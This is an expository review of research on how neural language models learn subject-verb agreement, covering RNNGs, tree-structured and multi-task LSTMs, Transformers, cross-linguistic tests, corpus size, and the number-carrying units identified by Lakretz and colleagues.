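*Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) introduced the RNNG, a network that builds a tree step by step. At each step, it opens a new phrase, generates a word or closes the current phrase. It keeps the unfinished tree on a stack, a list that changes only at one end. When it closes a phrase, a learned composition function merges the phrase's parts on the stack into a single element.

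The table traces "the keys to the cabinet" up to the verb. S, NP, PP and VP stand for sentence, noun phrase, prepositional phrase and verb phrase. Bold marks a phrase that the network has merged into one element.

| Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Open S, NP and a second NP, then generate "the keys" | (S (NP (NP the keys |
| Close the inner NP | (S (NP **the keys** |
| Open PP, generate "to", open NP, generate "the cabinet" | (S (NP **the keys** (PP to (NP the cabinet |
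| Close NP, then PP | (S (NP **the keys** **to the cabinet** |
| Close the outer NP | (S **the keys to the cabinet** |
| Open VP | (S **the keys to the cabinet** (VP |

When the network predicts "is" or "are", the whole subject phrase is a single element right next to the open verb phrase, however long the modifier is. The composition function still has to learn that the phrase gets its number from "keys" and not from "cabinet". *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (2016) reports evidence that it learns to identify the heads of phrases.

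An RNNG assigns a probability to a sentence x together with a tree y. The probability of the sentence alone is the sum over all its possible trees:

p(x) = Σ p(x, y)

There are usually too many trees to list, so for the agreement test Kuncoro and colleagues searched for likely trees up to the verb, once with each verb form, and compared the best tree for each form.

### Composition and brackets

An RNNG has two advantages over a plain LSTM. It learns from trees as well as words, and it composes phrases. To test these advantages separately, Kuncoro and colleagues added a third model, an ordinary LSTM that reads and predicts the brackets of the tree as if they were words. They trained all three on the 2016 Wikipedia sentences, using trees from an automatic parser for the two models that needed them.

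The brackets alone made little difference to agreement. The RNNG, which had the same trees and also composed phrases, was considerably better than both LSTMs on sentences with several attractors. With five attractors, its accuracy was 91.8 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent for the best earlier model. The improvement therefore came from how the network used the trees.

The order in which an RNNG builds its tree also mattered a little. A top-down RNNG opens each phrase before generating any of its words, as in the table above. A left-corner RNNG opens a phrase after completing its first part, and a bottom-up one waits until all the parts are complete. The error rates were:

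| Model | Two attractors | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 350 units | 5.8% | 9.6% | 14.1% |
| RNNG, top-down | 5.5% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| RNNG, left-corner | 5.4% | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| RNNG, bottom-up | 5.7% | 8.5% | 9.7% |

Only the top-down version has already opened a verb phrase when it predicts the verb. Kuncoro and colleagues describe it as the most anticipatory of the three.

These differences concern very rare sentences. The test set has 561 items with four attractors, so the gap between 14.1 and 8.9 per cent is about 29 sentences. With two attractors, the LSTM and the RNNG are almost equal. The LSTM was also the better model of ordinary text, with a lower perplexity than the RNNG, while the LSTM with brackets had the highest of the three, at 79.2. The stronger evidence for the RNNG is that it apparently performed better when the subject was no longer usually the first noun.

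A network may be able to gain some of this advantage without explicit trees. Kuncoro and colleagues cite work by Yogatama's group, which gave recurrent language models different kinds of memory and found that a stack worked best for agreement.

### Tree-structured LSTMs and 500 extra sentences

Lepori, Linzen and McCoy (2020), in *Representations of Syntax [MASK] Useful*, compared two LSTMs that combine words in the order set by a tree instead of from left to right. One used constituency trees, which group words into phrases, as in an RNNG, and the other used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The baseline was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads the sentence once in each direction.

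The researchers trained all the networks to predict the number of a hidden main verb in about 81,000 Wikipedia sentences, half with singular main verbs and half with plural ones. They then trained them briefly on 500 artificial sentences in which word associations gave no help, some of which contained attractors. The table shows accuracy before and after this extra training.

| Test sentences | BiLSTM before | BiLSTM after | Constituency before | Constituency after | Dependency before | Dependency after |
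|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attractors | 96.4% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| One | 74.6% | 76.6% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Two | 59.7% | 78.5% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 89.7% | 87.9% |
| Three | 48.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Four | 41.0% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 78.4% | 87.0% | 85.9% |
| Artificial | 96.0% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

Before the extra training, both tree-structured networks were far better than the BiLSTM on sentences with attractors. They were given a parse of each test sentence, which helped them a great deal. An RNNG has to build the tree as it processes the sentence.

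The dependency network did best on natural sentences with attractors but did no better than guessing on artificial ones. It adds together the verb's dependents and so loses the order of subject and object. Most of the artificial sentences have only two nouns, which share the same number half the time, so choosing the number of one at random is right about 75 per cent of the time. On natural sentences, the network could presumably tell the subject from the object by the words themselves.

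Extra training on a small set of artificial sentences raised the BiLSTM's accuracy with four attractors from 41.0 to 81.1 per cent. Lepori and colleagues present such training as a viable alternative to building structure into the network. But in the grammar they print for the artificial sentences, the subject is always the first noun, so the BiLSTM could have learned to agree with the first noun. That rule would get about 80 per cent of the Wikipedia items with several attractors right, which is close to the BiLSTM's actual scores. It would also explain why accuracy fell by almost 8 points on sentences without attractors, many of which begin with a noun that is not the subject. Lepori and colleagues suggest a related reason for the fall, that the extra training discouraged rules of thumb that work on simple sentences. Extra training sentences with nouns before the subject would test the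 first-noun explanation.

### Training on a second task

Another way to test whether the architecture is at fault is to keep the LSTM and give it a second task. In *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning*, Enguehard, Goldberg and Linzen (2017) trained a 500-unit LSTM to predict whether verbs are singular or plural and also to label words with supertags, detailed grammatical tags of the kind that Marvin and Linzen later used. "Smile", "build" and "seem" are all verbs but have different supertags. Once every word has the right supertag, the sentence has few possible parses.

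Training the LSTM on supertags first reduced its agreement error rate from 2.04 to as little as 1.24 per cent. The benefit was greater on difficult sentences and when the network had little agreement data. On a set of sentences with relative clauses, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 76.2 per cent. With 1 per cent of the agreement corpus, the LSTM was right on only 20.4 per cent of sentences with four attractors. Training on ordinary part-of-speech tags without singular or plural marking raised this to 40.1 per cent, and supertags raised it to 51.2 per cent. These results show that an LSTM can store more of the relevant structure than it usually learns from agreement examples alone.

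Enguehard and colleagues also trained a 50-unit LSTM on language modelling and number prediction together, with a separate output layer for each task. An LSTM trained on language modelling alone was only slightly better than chance at choosing the verb form in sentences with a noun between subject and verb. With joint training, the language model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one almost as reliably as the output layer trained for agreement chose the correct number. Its perplexity did not clearly change.

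The baseline in this second experiment was weak. Kuncoro and colleagues later got much better agreement from a 50-unit language model without a second task, so the experiment does not show that language models need one. But it shows that a network can get much better at agreement with almost no effect on perplexity, which helps explain why next-word training can leave agreement errors in place.

### Networks without recurrence

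Tran and colleagues also trained an early Transformer, which lacks the LSTM's recurrence (its word-by-word memory), on the same 2016 sentences as their tuned LSTM. The Transformer did slightly but consistently worse, and they concluded that recurrence was important for learning hierarchical structure.

At first, results from larger Transformers seemed to support the claim in the title of *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*. In that paper, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen compared their LSTMs with published scores for GPT and BERT on Marvin and Linzen's constructions. The Transformers were trained on far more text but did no better than the LSTMs in seven of the ten agreement conditions. The comparison was rough, because the LSTMs were tested on an easier set of very common verbs and scored by a different method. BERT, which normally uses the words on both sides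 of a gap, was given only the words before the verb.

Later results contradict the claim that agreement requires recurrence. On Marvin and Linzen's original verbs, GPT-2 almost always chose the right verb form across object relative clauses, where their LSTM had done no better than chance. A left-to-right Transformer also beat the LSTM in the French participle test. Tran and colleagues' finding may still hold for small networks trained on a few million words.

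### Basque

Most early tests used English or other European languages in which verbs agree only with their subjects. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, chose Basque, which has fairly free word order and verbs that agree with their subject, object and indirect object. Basque nouns carry suffixes that show their role and number. The suffix "-ak" is ambiguous because it can mark a singular subject of a verb with an object, a plural subject of a verb without one, or a plural object.

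A BiLSTM trained on about 936,000 sentences from Basque Wikipedia read each sentence with a verb removed and predicted the number of everything the verb agrees with. It was right 87.1 per cent of the time for subjects of transitive verbs, and 93.8 per cent for objects and subjects of intransitive verbs, which were scored as one group. The supervised LSTM of 2016 had been right more than 99 per cent of the time in English.

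Ambiguity and sentence complexity explain part of the difference. When the test used only single-verb sentences without "-ak", the two scores rose to 92.6 and 97.2 per cent. Some of the remaining items could not be answered from grammar alone, because Basque speakers often omit the subject and mark its number on the verb. Among sentences whose verb marks a plural subject of this kind, 55 per cent contained no word with the corresponding plural suffix.

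Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reversed the task. They left the verbs intact, removed the suffixes from the nouns and trained the network to restore them. This was difficult too. On a combined measure of missed and wrongly added suffixes, the network scored 83.2 out of 100 for "-ak" and 78.2 for the plural suffix "-ek". It tended to do better on nouns that belonged with the closest verb, so it may have used closeness as a shortcut. The researchers consider this explanation tentative because the easier nouns also differed in their distance from the verb.

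### English with altered word order

Basque differs from English in many ways, so a lower score on Basque could come from any of them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, changed one feature of English at a time. They took newspaper sentences with hand-annotated structure and moved the subject and object, with all their modifiers, around the verb. In the subject–object–verb version, "The man eats the apples" became "The man the apples eats". They then trained a BiLSTM to predict the number of the subject and the object of a missing verb.

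| Order | Subject accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Subject–object–verb | 90.6% | 79.2% |
| Verb–object–subject | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Verb–subject–object | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Object–subject–verb | 93.6% | 78.9% |
| Object–verb–subject | 95.7% | 83.7% |
| Random order in each sentence | 88.6% | 74.1% |

Among the fixed orders, subject accuracy was lowest in the two that put the object between the subject and the verb. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to a recency bias, a preference for linking the verb to the nearest candidate. Many verbs have no object, and in those sentences the subject is both the first and the nearest candidate. Such sentences fit both a rule that picks the first candidate and a rule that picks the nearest, and the network seems to favour the second rule.

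This bias does not match human languages. About 86.5 per cent put the subject first, followed by the verb and object in either order, and the subject–object–verb order that the network did poorly on is common. Many languages with that order mark the roles of nouns with case suffixes. When the researchers added such suffixes to English, the network predicted agreement significantly better in every word order, so case marking itself is unlikely to be the reason Basque is hard.

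The altered sentences keep English prepositions and most other features of English word order, so they also don't closely resemble those of a real subject–object–verb language. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) uses fully artificial languages to avoid these English features.

With English word order, the network's accuracy at predicting the subject's number rose from 94.7 to 95.7 per cent when it also had to predict the object's number. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that learning to find the head of a noun phrase for one task helps with the other.

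### Structures that no human language has

If an LSTM learned agreement because LSTMs are suited to human language, it should do worse on text with a structure unlike that of human language. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, tested this with the 650-unit language model and the 90 million words of Wikipedia text that Gulordava and colleagues had used. They inserted a marker at a random point in each sentence, changed what came after it, and trained a separate set of networks on each kind of change.

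| Change after the marker | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% |
| Reverse the remaining words | The man whose dog (marker) apples likes barks | 79.3% |
| Insert one word 23 times | The dog (marker) bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% |
| Replace each word according to a fixed random code | The man whose dog (marker) and copy Simpson | 75.6% |

In ordinary English, the pair "dog barks" is nested inside the pair "man … likes". In the reversed version, the two pairs cross, and the network has to match "barks" with "dog" after reading "likes". In the repeated version, it has to count to 23 and then choose "barks" right after a long run of the wrong form. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

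Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the LSTM has no bias towards the structures of human language. They regard this as a weakness in a model of human learners, who struggle with rules based on counting. In one study they cite, neither a man with an exceptional gift for languages nor a comparison group of ordinary adults could master a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence.

The experiment is good evidence against a strong bias of this kind, but it could have missed a weaker one. The standard errors ranged from 1.6 to 4.6 points, so the 6-point drop for repeated words may be real. The researchers also measured accuracy only after long training on a large corpus. A network that learned ordinary English faster than reversed English could still reach the same final score on both, and training on less text would reveal such a difference. The evidence from humans is also mixed.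 In another study that Mitchell and Bowers cite, German speakers did master unnatural rules in modified Italian and Japanese, though they responded more slowly and showed a different pattern of brain activity.

Nor does success on reversed sentences show that the network ignores structure in normal ones. A flexible learner might pick up hierarchical rules from hierarchical text and other rules from other text. To investigate this, Mitchell and Bowers looked at which of the network's weights mattered for each choice of verb. They started from the difference between the scores of the two forms,

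D = f(barks | the dog) − f(bark | the dog)

and calculated its gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight on D. They then measured the similarity between the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two items as the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A value of 1 means that training on either item would push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that, to a first approximation, training on one would not affect the other.

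The similarity was around 0.35 for different verbs after the same words, such as "barks" and "eats" after "the dog", and mostly close to zero for items that shared neither the verb nor the preceding words. The researchers infer that the network has no general mechanism for agreement and handles different cases with different weights. In the network trained on reversed text, the normal and reversed versions of the same sentence had a similarity of about 0.7, which they take as a sign that the network did not keep natural and unnatural structures apart.

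The last comparison is hard to interpret, because the two versions share the verb and the words before the marker. The near-zero values are more striking, but they do not rule out a small shared mechanism, because the gradients cover nearly 7 million weights and a few shared ones could be lost among the many that respond to particular words. Finding such a mechanism requires searching for the individual parts of the network that encode grammatical number.

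### More training text

To study corpus size, van Schijndel and colleagues trained 125 LSTMs. They used five layer sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units, and five amounts of Wikipedia text, from 2 to 80 million words, with five different samples of each amount. The test sentences followed Marvin and Linzen's templates but used only forms of "be" and "have", so that even the smallest corpus would contain both the singular and plural forms of each verb.

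When the subject was next to the verb, training on 10 million words was enough for more than 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on harder constructions improved unevenly. Averaged over all constructions, accuracy rose between 2 and 10 million words and again between 20 and 40 million, but there was no evidence of improvement between 10 and 20 million or between 40 and 80 million. Increasing the layer size beyond 400 units did not improve accuracy further. Accuracy on object relative clauses levelled off at about 80 per cent with "that" and 70 per cent without it.

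The larger networks did worse on "the authors laugh and have" than on "the authors know many different languages and have", although the second verb is closer to the subject in the first sentence. Neither attractors nor distance explains this failure. Adding training text beyond 10 million words helped only with the longer version. The networks had apparently learned something about long phrases that they did not apply to short ones.

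Van Schijndel and colleagues then estimated that an LSTM would need more than 10 billion words of training text to match people on any of the constructions where the LSTMs still did worse. They assumed that every doubling of the corpus would remove the same share of errors as the step from 20 to 40 million words. If that share were 10 per cent (an invented figure), halving the error rate would take between six and seven doublings, or nearly a hundred times as much text.

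The extrapolated figure is only a rough guide because it rests on a single doubling in a series where other doublings had no effect. The researchers also concluded that both LSTMs and Transformers probably need grammatical supervision or a stronger built-in bias to learn syntax reliably from realistic amounts of text. GPT-2's later scores show that a Transformer needs neither if it has enough text, but they don't show whether the amount a child hears would be enough.

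### Architecture and corpus size compared

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) varied both architecture and corpus size in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. They trained LSTMs, RNNGs, GPT-2 and an LSTM variant with a bias towards hierarchy on newspaper corpora of four sizes, from 1 to 42 million words. They evaluated the models on 34 sets of tests, only three of which concerned subject–verb agreement. Most tests required a model to get several comparisons right at once, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

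Architecture affected the scores more than corpus size did. One model trained with syntax trees matched a sequential model trained on about a hundred times as much text. Perplexity again did not reliably predict syntactic performance. On the largest corpus, the RNNG had a higher perplexity than the LSTM (69.57 versus 57.09) but did better on the syntactic tests. Corpus size mattered more for agreement, on which models trained on only 1 million words did poorly.

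Two features of the design may have exaggerated the effect of architecture. The LSTM had 256 units per layer, fewer than the 400 at which van Schijndel's group stopped finding improvements. The RNNG also had 256, but more weights overall. GPT-2's vocabulary of word fragments came from the version trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, which gave it indirect access to a much larger corpus. When Hu and colleagues retrained it with whole words, its syntactic scores fell sharply. The RNNG appeared to need less text, but that comparison omits the annotated sentences used to train the parser that supplied its trees.

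### Variety in subject–verb pairings

The content of the training text can matter as well as its quantity. The nearest-noun rule works in most English sentences, so a learner has little reason to prefer the correct rule. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, propose that word associations can help. In "the dog on the couch barks", a learner that has often seen "barks" with "dog" but rarely with "couch" could infer that "dog" is the noun linked to the verb. After many such cases, it could learn which position in the sentence the linked noun occupies and apply the rule to new words.

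This requires a balance. If every verb always had the same subject, the learner could simply memorise the pairs. If every noun were equally likely with every verb, the associations would provide no clue. Hobbs and McCoy controlled the balance with a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The probability of a verb's rth most common subject was

f(r) = K / r^α

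where K makes the probabilities add up to one. Each verb had 30 possible subjects in training. With α = 0, each has a probability of about 3 per cent. With α = 1.4, the most common one has about 40 per cent, the second 15 and the third 9. With α = 3, the most common has over 80 per cent.

The models were small two-layer Transformers rather than LSTMs. Each trained on sentences from a miniature language with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, such as "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so the text did not show whether the verb agreed with the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun. In the hardest test, the other nouns differed in number from the subject, and none of the nouns in the sentence had appeared with its verb in training.

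When α was about 1.4, the networks were almost perfect on this test. With more even pairings, they failed when other nouns differed in number from the subject, and with more predictable pairings, they failed on unfamiliar subject–verb combinations. Word associations can therefore help a network learn a rule that it then applies without them. Nonce sentences show whether a trained network still needs familiar word combinations, but not whether those combinations helped it learn.

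Hobbs and McCoy also analysed 2.8 million subject–verb pairs from speech addressed to English-speaking children. For the 100 most frequent verbs, the best-fitting α was 1.43, close to the best value for the networks. They caution against reading much into the match, because the miniature language differs so much from real speech. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) points out more generally that a network may succeed on synthetic text and still fail on natural language, where sentences that distinguish the right rule from a wrong one may be rare. Hobbs and McCoy removed such sentences from training, so their networks had less direct evidence for the rule than a child has. Yet children, and networks trained on speech to children, also make attraction errors, so a favourable mix of subjects and verbs is evidently not enough to prevent them.

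## The units that carry number in one LSTM language model

Lakretz and colleagues searched the individual units of an LSTM language model and found two, out of 1,300, that store the number of a distant subject until its verb appears. A third unit appears to control when these two store the number and when they discard it. The researchers concluded that LSTMs are "to some extent, implementing genuinely syntactic processing mechanisms". A year later, Mitchell and Bowers compared gradients over nearly 7 million weights in an LSTM of the same design and saw no general mechanism for agreement.

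Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, had already found LSTM units that keep track of line lengths, quotation marks and brackets. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found one unit among 4,096 that separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for all the units together.

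### The seven agreement tasks

The network was the English language model of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units each. Lakretz and colleagues number the units from 1 to 1,300, so units above 650 are in the second layer, which feeds the output.

They wrote templates for seven kinds of sentence, from very easy to fairly hard:

1. the boy greets the guy
2. the boy probably greets the guy
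3. the boy most probably greets the guy
4. the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy
5. the boy near Pat greets the guy
6. the boy near the car greets the guy
7. the boy near the car kindly greets the guy

A program filled the templates from short lists of 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs and 10 locations, chosen so that no combination would be absurd. Each task had a singular and a plural version, except the last two, which had four versions because "boy" and "car" can each be singular or plural. Each version had 600 sentences, and the researchers scored the network at the verb.

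With an attractor in a prepositional phrase, the intact network did well, getting 87.2 per cent of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" right and 92.0 per cent of those like "the boys near the car greet". Marvin and Linzen's LSTM, which had the same design and training text, got about 23 per cent right on similar items. Part of the difference must come from the scoring, since Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences. Another part may come from context, since Lakretz's group gave the network three ordinary Wikipedia sentences before each test sentence, which seems to help language models with isolated test items.

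### Accuracy without each unit

Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the network's 1,300 units in turn and tested the network on the agreement tasks each time. To ablate a unit, they set all the weights into and out of it to zero, so that the rest of the network received nothing from it. If many units together store the subject's number, losing one should hardly affect accuracy, whereas if only a few do, losing one of them should reduce it severely.

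No single ablation reduced accuracy much on the first three tasks, where the intact network scored at least 99.3 per cent. The table gives the results for the other tasks and the 2016 Wikipedia set. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
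| the boy near Pat | 99.3% | – | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boy near the car kindly | 99.5% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
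| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| the boys near the cars kindly | 99.8% | – | – |
| Wikipedia sentences (2016 set) | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Only removing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the hard versions to around chance. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural and unit 988 only when it was singular, so Lakretz's group calls them the plural unit and the singular unit. Together they are the long-range number units, and both are in the second layer.

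Because the correct verb form is the same for every sentence in a row of the table, a score near chance means only that the network chose that form about half the time. The damaged network chose the plural verb 48.0 per cent of the time after "the boys near the car" and 78.3 per cent of the time after "the boys near the cars". The second noun, which should be irrelevant, therefore changed how often it chose the plural by 30 points, compared with 7 points in the intact network. When the subject was singular, removing unit 988 increased the second noun's effect from 12 points to at least 35. The damaged network was still using number information, but much of it came from the wrong noun.

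The drop after "openly and deliberately" is a little different because no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. Apparently, the rest of the network also loses information about the subject's number over about three words.

### How the plural unit stores "boys"

Lakretz and colleagues first worked out how a number unit's gates would have to behave to solve the task, then recorded what the gates of units 776 and 988 actually did, averaged over all sentences of a type. The match was close. For the plural unit, reading "the boys near the car", the sequence goes like this:

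- At "boys", the forget gate closes and wipes out whatever the cell held before. The input gate opens and lets in a strongly negative candidate value. (Both long-range units happen to use negative values for the number they store.)
- At "near", the forget gate opens, so the cell keeps its value. The input gate starts to close.
- At "the" and "car", the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays shut, so the singular noun cannot overwrite the plural one.
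- Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit passes its value on.

A worked example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the cell still holds 0.20 from earlier text. Each new cell state is the sum of the two columns before it:

| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Kept from before | Added | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
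| boys | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.01 | −0.90 | −0.89 |
| near | 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.80 | −0.85 | −0.24 | −1.09 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.07 | 0.00 | −1.07 |
| car | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −1.04 | 0.02 | −1.03 |

"Car" offers a candidate of 0.90, but with the input gate almost shut it shifts the cell by only 0.02.

The row for "near" reproduces the one place where the real gates departed from the ideal solution. In both units, the input gate was lower at the word after the subject but not yet at zero. Lakretz's group speculates that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number, such as "conservation refugees", which the 2016 network treated as singular. The delay also lets the stored value grow. The candidate and the input gate are both smaller than 1 in size, so a single word can change the cell by less than 1, yet the singular unit's cell was below −1 just before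 the verb.

The singular unit works the same way, but with singular and plural reversed. Its input gate opens at "boy" but stays shut at "boys". In "the boys near the car", the gate must also stay shut at "car", although a singular noun normally opens it.

This arrangement explains why each ablation hurts agreement for only one grammatical number. In the ideal solution, the plural unit clears its cell at a singular subject and lets nothing in, so its value stays near zero and setting it to zero changes very little. After a plural subject, setting it to zero removes the stored number information.

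### From the stored value to the verb

The second layer's outputs feed directly into the scores for the next word. Each unit has one weight for every word in the vocabulary and adds its output times that weight to the word's score. When Lakretz and colleagues plotted the weights from units 776 and 988 to all the verbs in their sentences, the singular and plural forms fell into two separate groups. The weights also had the right signs for raising the scores of the matching verb forms. The plural unit stores "plural" as a negative value, so its weights to plural verbs must be negative to raise their scores. Two arbitrarily chosen units, 651 and 1300, showed no such separation.

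To continue the invented example, suppose the output gate is at 0.9 before the verb. The unit's output is then 0.9 × tanh(−1.03), or about −0.70. If its weight is −2 to "greet" and 2 to "greets", the unit adds 1.4 to the score of "greet" and subtracts 1.4 from that of "greets". This shifts the difference between the scores by 2.8, which multiplies the odds of "greet" over "greets" by about 16.

### Short-range number units

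No single ablation made the network fail the easiest tasks, so other units must carry number as well. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a diagnostic classifier to tell singular from plural subjects using the network's activity as it read the subject. They then applied it, without retraining, at every later word. They used only sentences with an attractor, such as "cars" in "the boy near the cars".

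They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sentence with a plural subject a higher "plural" score than a randomly chosen sentence with a singular subject. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the classifier gets every comparison backwards.

The classifier did well throughout the sentence when it was applied to unit 776 or unit 988 alone. When it was applied to all the other units together, it did fairly well up to the second "the", but its AUC fell to about 0 at the second noun. An AUC near 0 means that those units had switched to encoding the number of "cars", using the same code that they had used for "boy". If they had only lost the subject's number, the AUC would have fallen to 0.5.

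Ten units in the second layer, called the short-range number units, individually behave this way and have output weights that separate singular from plural verbs. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy tasks significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units. The same was true of ablating the ten together with the two long-range units.

Two sources of number information therefore affect the choice of verb. They agree after "the boys near the cars" and conflict after "the boys near the car". Lakretz's group noticed that the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network produced the wrong verb. If the plural unit widens the gap in favour of "greet" by 2.8, as in the example, and the short-range units narrow it by 3, the network will tend towards "greets" even though the plural unit still stores the number of "boys". Attraction errors would then come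 from interference at the output rather than from loss of the subject's number. But this observation was informal, and the paper leaves how the two kinds of unit interact to future work.

### Finding units that track tree depth

The long-range units work only if their gates open and close at the right words, and the right moment depends on the sentence's structure. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that follow structure regardless of number. As a stand-in for structure they used tree depth, the number of phrases that are still open at each word. One of their sentences, with its depths, is:

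Ten (1) really (2) ecstatic (3) cousins (3) of (4) four (5) teachers (6) are (2) quickly (3) laughing (4)

The depth climbs through the subject phrase and drops back to 2 at "are", where the subject phrase has closed.

Depth tends to increase with a word's position, so a unit that only counted words would seem to track it. To prevent this, the researchers generated 300 sentences of every length from 2 to 25 words and sampled from them so that each combination of position (7th to 12th word) and depth (3 to 8) appeared about equally often. This left 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts depth d from the outputs of all the units:

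d̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₃₀₀h₁₃₀₀ + constant

The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average depth. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. On sentences that the regression had not seen, R² was 0.85, and word frequency made hardly any difference. The researchers took the units whose weights lay more than three standard deviations from the mean and called them syntax units.

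A large weight in a regression does not prove that the network uses the unit. When several units carry similar information, the regression can divide the weight among them in many ways. Lakretz's group therefore ablated the syntax units as a group and compared the damage with that from 1,000 random groups of the same size:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | below 0.001 |
| the boys near the car | 0.052 |
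| the boy near the cars kindly | 0.011 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia sentences (2016 set) | 0.024 |

The units as a group evidently matter for agreement when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, though the p-value for "the boys near the car" is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Unit 1150 and the gates of the number units

Syntax unit 1150 had a particularly clear pattern. Its cell activity rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped abruptly right after. The pattern held when two adverbs, a prepositional phrase, or a relative clause with its own verb came between the subject and the main verb, as in "the boy that watches the dog greets". It held even with two nouns and two verbs in between. If the activity had dropped after the first verb following the subject, it would have dropped too early in the sentences with intervening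 verbs. The other syntax units had no pattern that was easy to interpret.

Lakretz and colleagues then looked at the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the number units. A gate's value is

gate = σ(w·h + r)

where h is unit 1150's output after the previous word, w is the weight from unit 1150 to this gate, and r is the sum of everything else that feeds the gate. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

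The weights turned out to be extreme. Measured in standard deviations from the average of all the weights feeding the same kind of gate, they were:

| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit 776 | Singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is active, its output is positive, so it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. These settings let a number unit hold its value between the subject and the verb. Suppose everything else cancels out (r = 0) and unit 1150 contributes 4 to the forget gate and −4 to the input gate. The gates are then 0.98 and 0.02, the values used for "the" and "car" in the example above, and the cell would keep 92 per cent of its value over four words. Without unit 1150's contribution, both gates would be 0.5, and the cell would keep only 6 per cent of its value over the same four words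 and admit half of every new candidate.

After the verb, unit 1150's output turns negative and its effects on the number units reverse, which lets them store the next subject's number. The researchers call the positive state a "remember flag" and the negative state an "update flag".

The number units also suppress each other. Each unit's output is negative while it holds a number, and its weights to the other unit's forget and input gates are positive. An active plural unit therefore pushes the singular unit's gates towards 0, which clears its cell and keeps it empty. As a result, only one unit provides a clear number signal at the verb.

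### Evidence for and against a syntactic mechanism

Lakretz's group found the number units through agreement errors and the syntax units through tree depth. The second search did not involve number, but one of the units it found has extreme connections to both number units. This is good evidence that the network's memory for number depends on more than the sequence of nouns.

The evidence that unit 1150 is the controller is weaker. The ablation that reduced accuracy removed all the syntax units together. Lakretz and colleagues also ablated each of the 1,300 units individually, including 1150, and only the loss of 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the hard tasks to chance. If unit 1150 alone controlled the gates, ablating it should have done about as much damage as ablating the number units, so other units presumably help. The researchers inferred unit 1150's control from the weights.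 A more direct test would be to change its output in the middle of a sentence and see whether the gates of 776 and 988 change in response.

The tasks are also quite narrow. The researchers left relative clauses out of the ablation tests because the verb inside the clause adds a second agreement problem. They recorded unit 1150's activity in relative clauses but did not test whether the number units are necessary there. This gap is significant because LSTMs perform worst on object relative clauses, such as "the farmer that the parents love".

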